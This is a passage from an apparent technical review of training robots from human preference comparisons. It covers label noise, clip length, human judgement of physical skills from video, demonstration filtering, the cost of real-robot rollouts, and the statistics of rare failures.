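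Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would help to show whether they had guessed or used a standard of their own, because people who had guessed would change their answers more often. If several people judged the pairs independently, their level of agreement would also show whether they shared a standard. Without such a test, the contradictions show that the programmed reward is a poor guide to what these people preferred, but they don't show why.

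### People who overrule the score

A small user study by Cao and colleagues offers better evidence that people sometimes judge by another standard. Five volunteers compared clips of a simulated arm opening a window. They saw two clips side by side, with each clip's total reward above it, and pressed an arrow key to choose one. Cao and colleagues told them to use the totals only when unsure and to avoid ties.

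In one example pair, the arm with the higher total moved in a way that could look clumsy or indirect. Most of the volunteers chose the clip with the lower total in comparisons of this kind. The screen showed which clip scored higher, so they can't have simply missed it. But Cao and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the point and don't give a rate of disagreement, so the study shows that people overrule the programmed reward, but not how often.

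The answers were still good enough to train a policy. Each training run used 400 answers in batches of 20. Giving all 400 would take about 20 to 35 minutes at the pace of Christiano's contractors. PEBBLE, a standard comparison method, performed poorly with so few. Cao and colleagues' method, which started from a simple reward for moving the hand towards the window handle, learned faster and succeeded more often. The starting reward may also have made the volunteers' job easier, because clips are easier to judge when the arm is near the handle.

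Different people may also have different standards. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* with 30 scripted users who judged robots by a weighted mix of three qualities. For two of the robots, these were stable posture, steady direction and closeness to a target speed. A user called a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5.

Suppose a clip scores 0.9 for posture, 0.5 for direction and 0.1 for speed. A user who gives posture a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each scores the clip 0.66 and calls it good. A user who gives speed the 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each scores it 0.34 and calls it bad. Neither user has made a mistake, but a reward model trained on both sets of answers gets contradictory labels for the same clip.

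Kim and colleagues' method groups users with similar answers and trains a policy for each group. On all four robots, using three or five groups satisfied users better than a single policy did. The method also beat those that modelled each user separately, because 50 to 100 answers per user were too few to train separate models well. The users were programs with known weights, so the experiment shows what would happen if people differed in this way, without testing whether they do.

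Evidence from real people is more limited. When Zhou and Biyik trained reward models on labels from crowdworkers, none of the five methods predicted the workers' answers well. They attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences, which the methods were not designed to handle. Careless answers would also make prediction difficult.

### Errors written into a program

Most research in this area avoids the problem by using a scripted teacher instead of people. The script is free and can answer thousands of questions without fatigue, but it is unrealistically consistent. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, therefore adds five human weaknesses to the scripted teacher.

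- A *stochastic* teacher prefers the clip with more reward only with some probability, and errs mostly on close pairs.
- A *myopic* teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning.
- A teacher that makes *mistakes* reverses a fixed share of its answers, however obvious the right one is.
- A teacher that *skips* gives no answer when neither clip shows anything good.
- A teacher that answers *equal* calls a pair a tie when the rewards are close.

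The first two fit into one formula, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^1\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^1\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^2\big)}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a clip and $r_t^1$ is the programmed reward at step $t$ of the first clip. A large $\beta$ makes the teacher reliable, and $\beta = 0$ makes its choices random. All steps count equally if $\gamma = 1$, but if $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step of a 25-step clip has 8 per cent of the weight of the last.

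Myopia is an odd thing to list as an error. A person who cares most about where the pen ends up would give the same answers as a myopic teacher, and those answers would be correct if the final position is the goal. All five errors rest on the assumption that the programmed reward is what the person wants, so none of them describes someone who prefers a graceful movement to an efficient one.

Some labelling errors do much more damage than others. In Cao and colleagues' button-pressing task, reversing 10 per cent of the labels at random cut the success rate of a standard comparison method to 16 per cent, and reversing 15 per cent cut it to 2 per cent. Starting from a hand-written reward raised those rates to 99 and 46 per cent. In a separate test, another standard method still succeeded 72 per cent of the time with a stochastic teacher, which mostly confuses clips that are almost equally good.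 The two tests used different methods and lengths of training, but the large gap is consistent with the difference in errors. Confusing two similar clips does little harm because, unlike preferring a clear failure to a clear success, it barely misleads the reward model.

Yang and colleagues found their own method much more robust. Its performance on a four-legged robot declined only gradually as they corrupted up to 20 per cent of the labels. This was partly because they sometimes turned a preference into a tie instead of reversing it, which is less harmful. Their method had also learned how the robot moves from a large unlabelled log before it was trained on any preferences, so it had less to learn from the labels. Cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 reduced its performance by only about 10 per cent. Kim and colleagues also reported that their method kept most of its advantage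 when simulated errors changed 16 or 28 per cent of labels.

### Helping people to see the difference

A better interface may help people notice more in a clip. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, watched 12 people compare videos of robots. They found that people overlooked less obvious features, settled on a standard after seeing only part of what mattered, and got tired when judging many pairs. Their labelling system highlights unusual features of each trajectory and extracts the video frames that show them. It also orders the pairs according to difficulty and warns people when their answers are inconsistent.

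In one study, 42 people each judged 105 pairs of pick-and-place trajectories, using either a new system that points out certain features or an ordinary interface. Those with the new system noticed more relevant details, found it easier to decide on a standard and answered more consistently, without a significant increase in mental effort. This suggests that some of the apparent noise in people's answers comes from the display. But pointing out features also influences what people consider important, so their answers may be more consistent partly because they all adopted the system's standard.

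Yuan and colleagues worked on a larger scale, using their platform Uni-RLHF to collect labels from crowdworkers for 30 tasks and more than 15 million steps of recorded behaviour. They filtered the labels twice to remove unreliable answers. They report that policies trained using these labels were competitive with policies trained on carefully designed rewards. But many of the tasks come from D4RL, where a policy can do well despite a bad reward, so the result is weaker evidence that the labels are good than it seems.

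The platform also lets people give other kinds of answer. They can compare two walking robots separately on speed, stride length and posture, so they don't have to combine several standards into one choice. They can rate a single clip as good, average or bad, which Yuan and colleagues consider less demanding than a comparison. In a long task, they can mark the few moments that matter, such as picking up a key and opening a door. All of these answers give the learner more information about why one attempt was better, but they require the designer to make more decisions about what people can express.

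### How long a clip should be

The length of a clip affects both how much a person can see and how much the method can learn from their answer. In a very short clip, an arm moving to the left may be heading for the cup or away from it. Christiano and colleagues' method failed to learn the first level of the Atari game *Q\*bert* from human answers, and they suspected that short clips of the game were confusing. Yang and colleagues had similar trouble with a simulated point that had to find its way through a maze. They think that clips of 25 steps were often too short to show whether the point was making progress, although their data also contained few visits to the hardest goal.

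A long clip gives more context but mixes good behaviour with bad. Suppose a robot grasps a cup well in the first half of a clip and drops it in the second, and the reward model should score these halves +2 and −2. In the other clip, the robot does nothing useful or harmful, so each half scores 0. Both clips total 0, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either one, and their choice gives no information about the grasp. If the person compared the halves separately, the model predicts they would prefer the grasp to doing nothing 88 per cent of the time, and the drop 12 per cent.

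Zhou and Biyik point out that real robot datasets often record only whether each attempt succeeded, so they had to compare complete attempts when they used such data. The reward model then has to infer which of the many steps mattered from a single answer per comparison.

Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while just to understand what was happening in a short clip, so shortening clips did not always reduce the time per answer proportionally. The time grew in proportion to length only for longer clips, and they tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. They also found that a longer clip helped train the reward model more per answer but less per frame.

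The most detailed recent figures on clip length come from Yang and colleagues, who trained a simulated two-legged walker with clips of four lengths. The simulator advances in steps of 0.025 seconds, so the clips lasted between about 0.6 and 5 seconds. Higher scores are better:

| Task | 25 steps (0.6 s) | 50 steps (1.25 s) | 100 steps (2.5 s) | 200 steps (5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 978 | 987 | 982 | 980 |
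| Run | 495 | 491 | 497 | 504 |
| Walk | 874 | 937 | 951 | 962 |
| Flip | 758 | 665 | 806 | 606 |

Yang and colleagues had expected longer clips to work better, but length made almost no difference for standing and running. They suggest that these movements repeat, so a short clip shows much the same thing as a long one. But walking is also repetitive, and its score was 9 per cent lower with the shortest clips than with the longest. For flipping, the scores went up and down without a clear trend, and the longest clips did worst. Most of these scores are averages of only three training runs.

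A program supplied all the labels by comparing the clips' programmed rewards. It can compare 0.6-second clips of walking as reliably as 5-second clips, which a person may not be able to do. The experiment therefore measures how much worse the reward model gets with shorter clips, but not whether people find them harder to judge. It also leaves out the time people would need. Watching 2,000 pairs side by side would take about 2 hours 50 minutes with the longest clips and 21 minutes with the shortest. But if people still needed three to five seconds to answer, 2,000 answers would take between 1 hour 40 minutes and 2 hours 50 minutes even with the shortest clips, and people would spend most of that time working out what the robot was doing.

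## Physical skills that people perform but cannot judge from video

Longer clips and better displays help only if the video contains the information the viewer needs. Someone tying a shoelace feels the knot tighten, but a video may look much the same whether the knot is tight or loose. Missing sensations are one reason a person might do a task well but judge a recording of it badly. Practised movements also need little conscious attention, so a skilled person may not know what makes them work. A viewer who sees everything may still approve of a movement that a robot can't copy reliably. Any of these problems could explain the odd labels for the simulated pen.

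How well people judge a physical skill from video depends largely on who is watching and what the recording shows. Psychologists and sports scientists have studied people watching physical skills for decades, though mostly in work unrelated to robots. People who can perform a movement often judge it better than people who have only watched it. The results don't support a general rule that physical skills are hard to judge.

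### Pressure and depth

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is a useful test case because sensors in a training manikin measure what the rescuer's hands do. European guidelines recommend chest compressions 5 to 6 centimetres deep, at 100 to 120 a minute. In *Feasibility of video-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation when the lay responder is alone* (Bánfai, Betlehem and colleagues, 2025), ten university workers propped up a phone and performed compressions for 30 seconds, once in a living room and once in a yard. Five instructors, with an average of ten years' teaching experience, then watched the 20 recordings. They judged hand position correctly 86 per cent of the time and rate 84 per cent of the time, but depth only 32 per cent of the time.

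If the instructors were choosing between too shallow, correct and too deep, guessing would have been about as accurate. Yet they rated the videos 3.1 out of 4 for how well they could assess depth, so they seem not to have realised how little they could tell. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the published results for videos 11 to 15 are identical to those for five earlier videos. The averages may therefore rest on fewer than 20 separate recordings.

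Sharper video would probably not help much. In *Impact of video quality when evaluating video-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, 93 paramedics and emergency physicians judged videos showing either correct CPR or one of six common errors. They correctly judged 71.5 per cent of the low-quality videos and 77.3 per cent of the high-quality ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later study by the same group, *Influence of professional background on assessment of simulated cardiopulmonary resuscitation videos*, found that both professions often mistook incomplete release of the chest for shallow compression. In both errors, the hands visibly move a shorter distance. The rescuer has a better chance of telling them apart, because incomplete release involves leaning on the chest between compressions, while shallow compression involves pressing too lightly.

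Watching in person doesn't solve the problem either. In *Assessing practical skills in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Sánchez González, Martínez and colleagues, 2017), three accredited instructors watched 54 ambulance technicians perform CPR on a manikin and scored each from 0 to 100, using the same criteria as the manikin's software. About 70 per cent of their scores differed from the manikin's by more than 10 points, and the instructors also agreed poorly with one another. The technicians could feel the chest under their hands, yet they averaged only 55 out of 100 by the manikin's measurements. The study therefore shows that watching is a poor way to measure compressions, but it doesn't show that the person doing them knows much better.

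For a robot, the full log of a demonstration matters because it can contain information that the video lacks. ALOHA's log also records how hard the operator was pushing, which a cloned policy can learn from but a person comparing two clips can't see. Teleoperators feel little of what the gripper touches, so the argument that demonstrators know things by touch that video doesn't show is weaker for them. It is stronger for people who push the arm through a movement by hand or record the task with handheld grippers.

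### Judging weight from points of light

People can judge some forces from video. Runeson and Frykholm (1981), in *Visual perception of lifted weight*, filmed a person lifting and carrying a box so that only 21 bright patches on the body and the box were visible. Their 26 observers could still judge how heavy the box was. In a follow-up two years later, the lifters tried to mislead observers about the weight. The psychologist Geoffrey Bingham recounts that the observers recognized the deception and judged the real weight fairly accurately. A lifter can raise a light box slowly to make it seem heavy, but it is harder to fake the way the body leans to balance a load.

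Observers don't necessarily rely on the cues that are hardest to fake. In *Perception of kinematic characteristics in the motion of lifted weight*, 30 people identified weights between 5 and 25 kilograms from the lift alone. In a further experiment that varied the cues separately, the speed of the lift influenced observers most. The object's size can also sway their judgement, according to *The relative influences of movement kinematics and extrinsic object characteristics*.

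*Visual Perception of Lifted Weight From Kinematic and Static (Photographic) Displays* reports six studies that provide the most direct comparison between watching and doing. Observers sometimes judged weight about as accurately by watching as by lifting weighted boxes themselves, and they could tell weights apart even from photographs of some stages of the action. This is strong evidence that people can sometimes judge force by sight.

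People can judge an object's weight by watching a person handle it, because the person's body visibly adjusts to the load, but this may not carry over to robots. A robot arm bolted to a table doesn't lean, and if its motors are strong enough, it may move a full cup and an empty one in almost the same way. Judging the robot is closer to judging CPR, where the viewer has to estimate a difference of about a centimetre in how far the hands press down.

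### Skill without a description

Skilled people often remember little of what they have just done. When golfers write down what they recall of their last putt, experts list about two fewer steps in its mechanics, such as the position of the hands, than novices do. In *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, experienced golfers putted as accurately while listening for words as without the distraction, and they recognised more of the words afterwards than novices did. *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008) reports that describing their stroke in words made skilled golfers perform worse afterwards but had no such effect on less skilled ones.

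Psychologists dispute how well experts' reports capture what they think about while they play. But experts who can't describe a good stroke may still recognise one, and to compare two strokes, they only have to choose the better one, not explain why. Poor introspection is a bigger obstacle to writing a scoring rule than to comparing strokes.

Basketball players can in fact tell a good deal from video. Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, showed free throws to ten elite players, ten experienced watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten novices. Half of the shots went in. The researchers stopped each clip at one of ten points, between 0.43 and 1.62 seconds after the start, and the viewer answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". The last column of the table leaves out the "don't know" answers:

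| Viewers | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Correct when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

Years of watching basketball gave the coaches and journalists no significant advantage over the novices. They answered "don't know" less often but also made more mistakes, though the difference in mistakes narrowly missed significance. The players' advantage appeared early in the shot. They already gave more correct answers than "don't know" answers when the clip stopped at 0.57 seconds, before the ball left the shooter's hand at 0.78 seconds. Novices did so only when the clip ran until the ball was about to leave the hand. Once the ball was close to the basket, hardly anyone made a mistake.

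The players must have been reading the shooter's body, and Aglioti and colleagues think they did so partly by using their own motor systems. In a second experiment, the researchers used magnetic pulses to stimulate the motor cortex of people watching shots, and measured the response in their hand and forearm muscles. Basketball clips increased the response in both players and experienced watchers, but only players showed a specific response, at a particular moment, to shots that were going to miss.

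With ten people in a group, these percentages are rough. Elite players may also have been unusually good at reading movement before they ever played, in which case playing did not cause the difference. Knoblich and Flach (2001), in *Predicting the Effects of Actions*, avoided this problem by having both the person in each clip and someone else judge it. They filmed 104 people, none of them experts, throwing darts at the upper, middle and lower thirds of a board. At least a week later, each person watched their own throws and another participant's. The clips stopped just before the dart left the hand, and the viewer predicted which third it would hit.

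The results are in units of $d'$, which is 0 for someone who can't tell two adjacent thirds apart and rises as they get better at it. In the first half of the trials, people did equally well with their own throws (0.59) and with other people's (0.57). In the second half, they did better with their own, by 0.74 to 0.60. If a viewer has no bias towards either answer, the share of correct choices between two adjacent thirds is

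$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The advantage in the second half then amounts to 64 per cent against 62 per cent. Over the whole experiment it was only marginally significant ($p = 0.09$). What the camera showed made more difference. Viewers who could see the thrower's head and body scored 0.79, those who saw the body without the head scored 0.60, and those who saw only the arm scored 0.48. A clip of a robot arm is most like the last of these, with no face or gaze to show where the movement is aimed.

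People can also learn to predict throws without making any. In *Evidence for dual mechanisms of action prediction dependent on acquired visual-motor experiences*, one group practised throwing darts while another watched interrupted clips and learned where each dart had landed. Both groups got better at predicting. Moving the right arm during the test interfered with the throwing group's predictions but not the watching group's, which suggests the groups predicted in different ways.

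Predicting whether a ball will go in is a narrower task than judging how well someone threw it. Still, none of these experiments gives a reason to distrust skilled performers as judges. If anything, they suggest that the operators who recorded a robot's demonstrations should also compare the clips of its behavior, or that other raters should first watch some attempts and be told afterward how each one turned out.

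### Agreement among gymnastics judges

Gymnastics relies on judges to assess physical skill by eye, and they often agree well. In *Judging in Rhythmic Gymnastics at Different Levels of Performance*, Leandro, Ávila-Carvalho and colleagues (2017) analysed four difficulty scores for each of 288 routines at the 2013 World Championships. Consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was mostly above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Reliability and validity of judging in women's artistic gymnastics at University Games* reports that, at the 2009 Games, the judge whose scores differed most from the final scores was off by 0.34 points on average. However, three of the 20 judges in the apparatus finals gave scores that matched the others' unusually poorly.

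Artistry looks like a harder thing to judge. *The judging of artistry components in female gymnastics* examined deductions for 194 competitors on the balance beam and found an average correlation of only 0.6 between pairs of judges. It blames vague definitions in the rules. But much of the apparent gap between 0.6 and 0.90 comes from the choice of statistic. Alpha describes a whole panel, and it rises with the number of judges $k$ as well as with the average correlation $\bar r$ between them:

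$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

The average score of four judges has a reliability of 0.90 if their individual scores correlate at about 0.69. The five beam judges, whose scores correlate at 0.6, would reach 0.88. Averaging the scores of several moderately reliable judges therefore gives a fairly reliable score, even for artistry.

Unlike volunteers seeing a robot for the first time, gymnastics judges have a detailed scoring code and training in how to apply it. Experience also seems to help. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* describes a study in which experienced judges made about 12 errors and less experienced ones about 21, although it compared only four judges with three. In figure skating, *Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists’ Gaze Location and Kinematics Data* found that judges and skaters with the same experience of performing a double axel were equally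 accurate. Both groups made larger errors on a video of top-ranked skaters, possibly because they recognised the skaters. Judges who share such a bias can agree closely and still be wrong.

### Demonstrations that look fine but teach badly

A person may judge correctly how well a movement was performed but misjudge how useful it is to a robot. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) give the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. A human operator can do this, but a robot that copies the grip may drop the spoon.

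Their method, Demo-SCORE, finds such demonstrations by letting the robot try to copy them. They train a policy on all the demonstrations, run it at several stages of training and record which attempts succeed. A small network then learns to estimate, from the robot's state $s_t$ at each step, the probability $q(s_t)$ that an attempt will succeed. Each demonstration gets the average of these estimates over its $T$ steps:

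$$\bar q = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(s_t)$$

Chen and colleagues discard every demonstration whose average falls below the average for the robot's own attempts and train a new policy on the rest.

Discarding some of the demonstrations helped considerably, even though all of them had succeeded. On four tasks with a real ALOHA robot, each with 40 to 120 demonstrations, the success rate rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, and by almost 30 on average. Each policy was tested in 30 trials, so chance alone is unlikely to explain an average gain this large. For picking up a strawberry, the method tended to remove demonstrations that approached from above instead of from the side. For a marker pen, it removed those that gripped the edge of the cap. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the success rate rose from zero to 20 per cent.

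A demonstration can complete a task and still be a poor example to imitate. In one simulated task, two robot arms had to pick up a peg and a socket and join them. Some of the scripted demonstrations held the parts in a way that could hide them from the overhead camera during insertion. This didn't stop the scripts from completing the task, but it could leave a policy that depended on the camera without a view of the parts. Across several mixtures of demonstrations, filtering the demonstrations raised average success from 58 to 91 per cent. Keeping them all and adding the robot's own successful attempts reached only 80 per cent.

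Chen and colleagues say that such differences can be hard even for experts to recognise. They found that filtering by the robot's experience works better than no filtering, but they didn't ask anyone to sort the demonstrations, so we don't know how well a person would have done. Anyone can see whether a gripper comes from above or from the side. A viewer might not know that this matters, but could learn it by watching the robot fail a few times. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that manual selection has shown promise in building general-purpose robot models, and in the ALOHA shirt experiment even a crude preference for short recordings seemed to help.

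Other methods also measure how a demonstration affects the policy. *CUPID* (2025) uses the robot's attempts to estimate how much each demonstration raises or lowers performance, and filters out the worst. Its estimates become noisier with fewer attempts, so it can add a second score that penalises demonstrations with erratic effects. That score may help with precise movements but mislead on other tasks. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates how much each recorded step helps the policy predict a small set of trusted demonstrations. A person has to choose the trusted set, so the method still relies on human judgement of quality. Some of the bad demonstrations it removes are outright failures, which a person could have spotted.

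Unsuitable demonstrations are a bigger problem for people who sort recordings for a robot to copy than for people who compare the robot's own attempts, because a clip of the robot dropping the spoon already shows that the grip doesn't suit it. Demo-SCORE itself depends on judgements of the robot's attempts. Each real task needed 100 to 125 attempts marked as successes or failures, or by the number of stages completed for the jellybean task. In simulation, 10 attempts at each of the earlier stages of training and 50 at the last were enough to raise success on another peg task from 80 to 92 per cent.

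## The cost and danger of running an unfinished policy

Chen and colleagues needed at least 100 attempts by a real robot on each task to identify the demonstrations that trained it badly. Learning from comparisons usually takes more attempts. A failed attempt in a simulator uses only computing time, but a real robot may drop a cup, which someone then has to pick up or replace.

### Why the policy has to run

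The reward model needs new rollouts to stay accurate as the policy changes, and the policy needs them to discover better behaviour. If a robot arm always grasps a cup by its rim, comparing its attempts may teach it to grip the rim more gently but can't show that the handle works better. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore try random variations and repeat the ones that get more reward.

On a hard task, a policy that learns by trying random variations may never earn any reward. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains real robot arms by reinforcement learning. In a test without demonstrations or human corrections, it failed at all three tasks: pushing a memory card into its slot, fitting a car dashboard and flipping an object in a pan. Preference comparisons might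 have given it more information than the simple success signal it used, but only if some of its failures were visibly better than others.

### What a physical attempt costs

An attempt takes up the robot's time, and afterwards a person or a scripted movement has to put the objects back. Somebody usually watches, and sometimes something breaks. If one person supervises one robot, the cost of an attempt is roughly

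$$c = w\,(t_{\text{run}} + t_{\text{reset}}) + p\,d$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage, the two times are in hours, $p$ is the chance of damage and $d$ is what the damage costs. At an illustrative $20 an hour, a 30-second attempt with a 30-second reset costs 33 cents in labour. If one attempt in a hundred breaks a $100 part, damage adds a dollar. The chance of damage is likely to be highest early in training, when the policy knows least. For a car, or a robot working near people, $d$ includes injuries and deaths, so even a very small $p$ may be unacceptable.

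In simulation, the slowest part of a comparison is getting the person's answer. On a real robot, two such attempts and their resets take two minutes, while the person may need only a few seconds to answer after watching them. Two teleoperated demonstrations would occupy the robot for just as long and would also give it examples of what to do. Using each attempt in several pairs reduces the robot time per comparison, but it gives the reward model no new behaviour to learn from.

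The number of attempts varies widely. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, cites QT-Opt, an early project in which robots learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real grasps. At ten seconds each, these would take about 1,600 hours of robot time. HIL-SERL trained for only 1 to 2.5 hours on 11 of its 12 tasks and for six hours on the other, including resets and computation.

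Longer tasks take more robot and operator time. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a robot from its own experience to assemble cardboard boxes. Each of two rounds used 960 attempts, and in tests the robot had ten minutes to finish a box. If each training attempt took the full ten minutes, one round would need 160 hours of robot time. An expert operator took part in 360 of the 960 attempts, which would be up to 60 hours of skilled work.

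The cost of breakage is harder to estimate. Luo and colleagues used a low-level controller that limits how hard the robot arm can push, so that the policy could try random actions safely. They report that training did not damage the delicate computer parts. Such precautions make some experiments practical, but they don't make it safe for a policy to steer at random on a public road.

### Learning from a log

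People can avoid new rollouts by comparing existing recordings. For example, *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) used 100 recordings of a real robot arm, about 60 per cent of them successful. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, supplied the preferences in place of a person. Training required no new rollouts, but somebody had already steered the arm from a keyboard to make the recordings.

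The log also has to cover the behaviour that the developer wants. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) makes this condition precise. Its algorithm finds all the reward functions that fit people's answers about equally well, then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable of them, measured against a reference such as the average logged behaviour. A policy that strays far from the log scores badly, because some plausible reward function will give its unfamiliar behaviour a very low reward.

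Suppose the developer wants to match a target policy. Leaving out constants, Zhan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy falls short of the target's expected reward by at most

$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled pairs and $M$ reflects how many different reward functions the algorithm considers. The factor $\kappa$ is large when some differences in reward are so big that the answers are nearly certain and carry little information. $C$ depends on coverage and is small if the log contains plenty of behaviour like the target's. If $C$ doubles, the developer needs four times as many pairs for the same guarantee. If the target depends on behaviour that is absent from the log, $C$ can be infinite, and there is no guarantee.

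The log only has to cover what the target policy does, but covering each step separately may not be enough. Suppose a task has ten independent decisions, and the robot in the log chose correctly half the time at each one. Every correct choice appears often, but only one trajectory in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ gets all ten right. In the worst case, the number of pairs needed is proportional to that figure, so this log needs about a thousand times as many pairs as a log of perfect attempts, and with 30 decisions the factor exceeds a billion.

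Zhan and colleagues also prove that if all we know is that the log covers each step, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy from comparisons of whole trajectories, however many pairs it has. As with long clips, each answer concerns only the total reward of each trajectory, whereas a log used for ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward for every step.

These are worst-case results. A simple reward function lets the algorithm generalise from partly successful attempts, and comparisons of single actions need much less coverage than comparisons of whole trajectories. Still, the theorem helps explain why demonstrations are convenient, since a log of skilled demonstrations covers skilled behaviour by definition. The log may not cover the situations that a cloned policy's mistakes lead to.

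Even with a useful log, a reward model can still be poor if it is trained on few comparisons. In simulated walking tasks, Yang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on comparisons gave most movements middling scores, whatever their true reward. Policies chosen using those scores did substantially worse than policies chosen using the true reward.

### Failures too rare to compare

Some failures are so rare that comparisons hardly ever include them. Suppose one policy fails in 1 of 10,000 clips and another in 1 of 20,000. If a person compares a random clip from each, the chance that the pair contains any failure is

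$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)\approx 0.00015$$

or about 1 in 6,700. At three to five seconds an answer, a person would work for roughly six to nine hours per failure.

A single failure wouldn't show which policy is safer, because the safer one accounts for a third of the failures. It takes about 70 failures to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a two-to-one split from an even one at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Seeing that many would take nearly 470,000 comparisons, or about 390 to 650 hours of work.

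Training a reward model is harder still. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, 6,700 comparisons include about 670 random answers and only one that concerns a failure. The model may learn a lot about smoothness but almost nothing about crashes. Developers can collect more relevant examples by searching their logs for dangerous scenes, and they can label a crash as a failure without comparing it with a second clip. Demonstrations also contain few emergencies, because good drivers seldom get into them.

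Showing that a policy is safe also takes a great deal of driving. If crashes happen independently at a rate of $r$ per kilometre, the chance of driving $n$ kilometres without one is $e^{-rn}$. This falls to 5 per cent when

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cite an American rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres. A car would have to drive 2.4 million kilometres without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it crashes no more often than that.

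Deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did the same kind of calculation in 2016 for the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A cloned policy needs this evidence just as much as one trained on comparisons. But the comparison loop keeps changing the policy, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

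### Robots that improve through practice

Despite these costs, real robots now learn from their own attempts, and some do much better than robots trained by imitation alone. In HIL-SERL, an operator first spends about five minutes recording examples of success and failure to train a network that recognises success, then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Next, the arm practises. The operator takes over with a handheld controller when it gets stuck, and does so less often as the arm improves.

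Luo and colleagues compared this with imitation from the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. They tested each policy 100 times:

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% |

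Across all 12 tasks, imitation had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL was also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation. A robot that learns by copying its operator can't easily become faster than the operator, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing sooner.

This is strong evidence against relying on imitation alone for precise work, but it isn't evidence for comparisons, because people supplied success labels, demonstrations and corrections and never chose between two clips. The corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the system flipped the object every time, but it inserted the memory card in only 48 per cent of trials and never fitted the dashboard. By the calculation used for cars, the perfect scores over 100 trials can't rule out a failure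 rate of up to 3 per cent.

Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, starts with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot practises, and raters judge several aspects of each attempt, which the researchers combine into a single label of success or failure. A second network, the value function, learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success. RECAP uses its predictions to estimate the advantage of an action, meaning how much better things went than expected over the next $n$ steps:

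$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+n-1} r_i + V(o_{t+n}) - V(o_t)$$

Each step before the end has a reward $r_i$ of −1, and $V$ is minus the predicted number of steps remaining. Suppose the network predicts 40 more steps and, ten steps later, predicts 25. The advantage is $-10-25+40=5$, so the robot is five steps ahead of the earlier prediction. RECAP marks each action as good or bad according to whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and marks every human correction as good. The policy then learns to imitate all the recorded actions with their marks as an extra input, which is set to "good" at test time.

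Practice more than doubled successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate in folding varied clothes and in making espresso. On a simpler laundry task, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised successful attempts per hour by 50 per cent. In another test, the robot at first often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, also without corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97 per cent of the time.

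Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still had to label the robot's attempts, correct its mistakes and reset the scene. They found corrections useful for large errors but not for subtler qualities such as speed, partly because a person taking over disrupts the task. The robot had to improve those qualities through practice.

### Comparisons on real robots

A fair comparison needs two attempts made under the same conditions. If a cup starts in a slightly different place, one attempt may look better only because it was easier. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that methods which require two trajectories under the same conditions are infeasible in the real world, and it uses human interventions instead.

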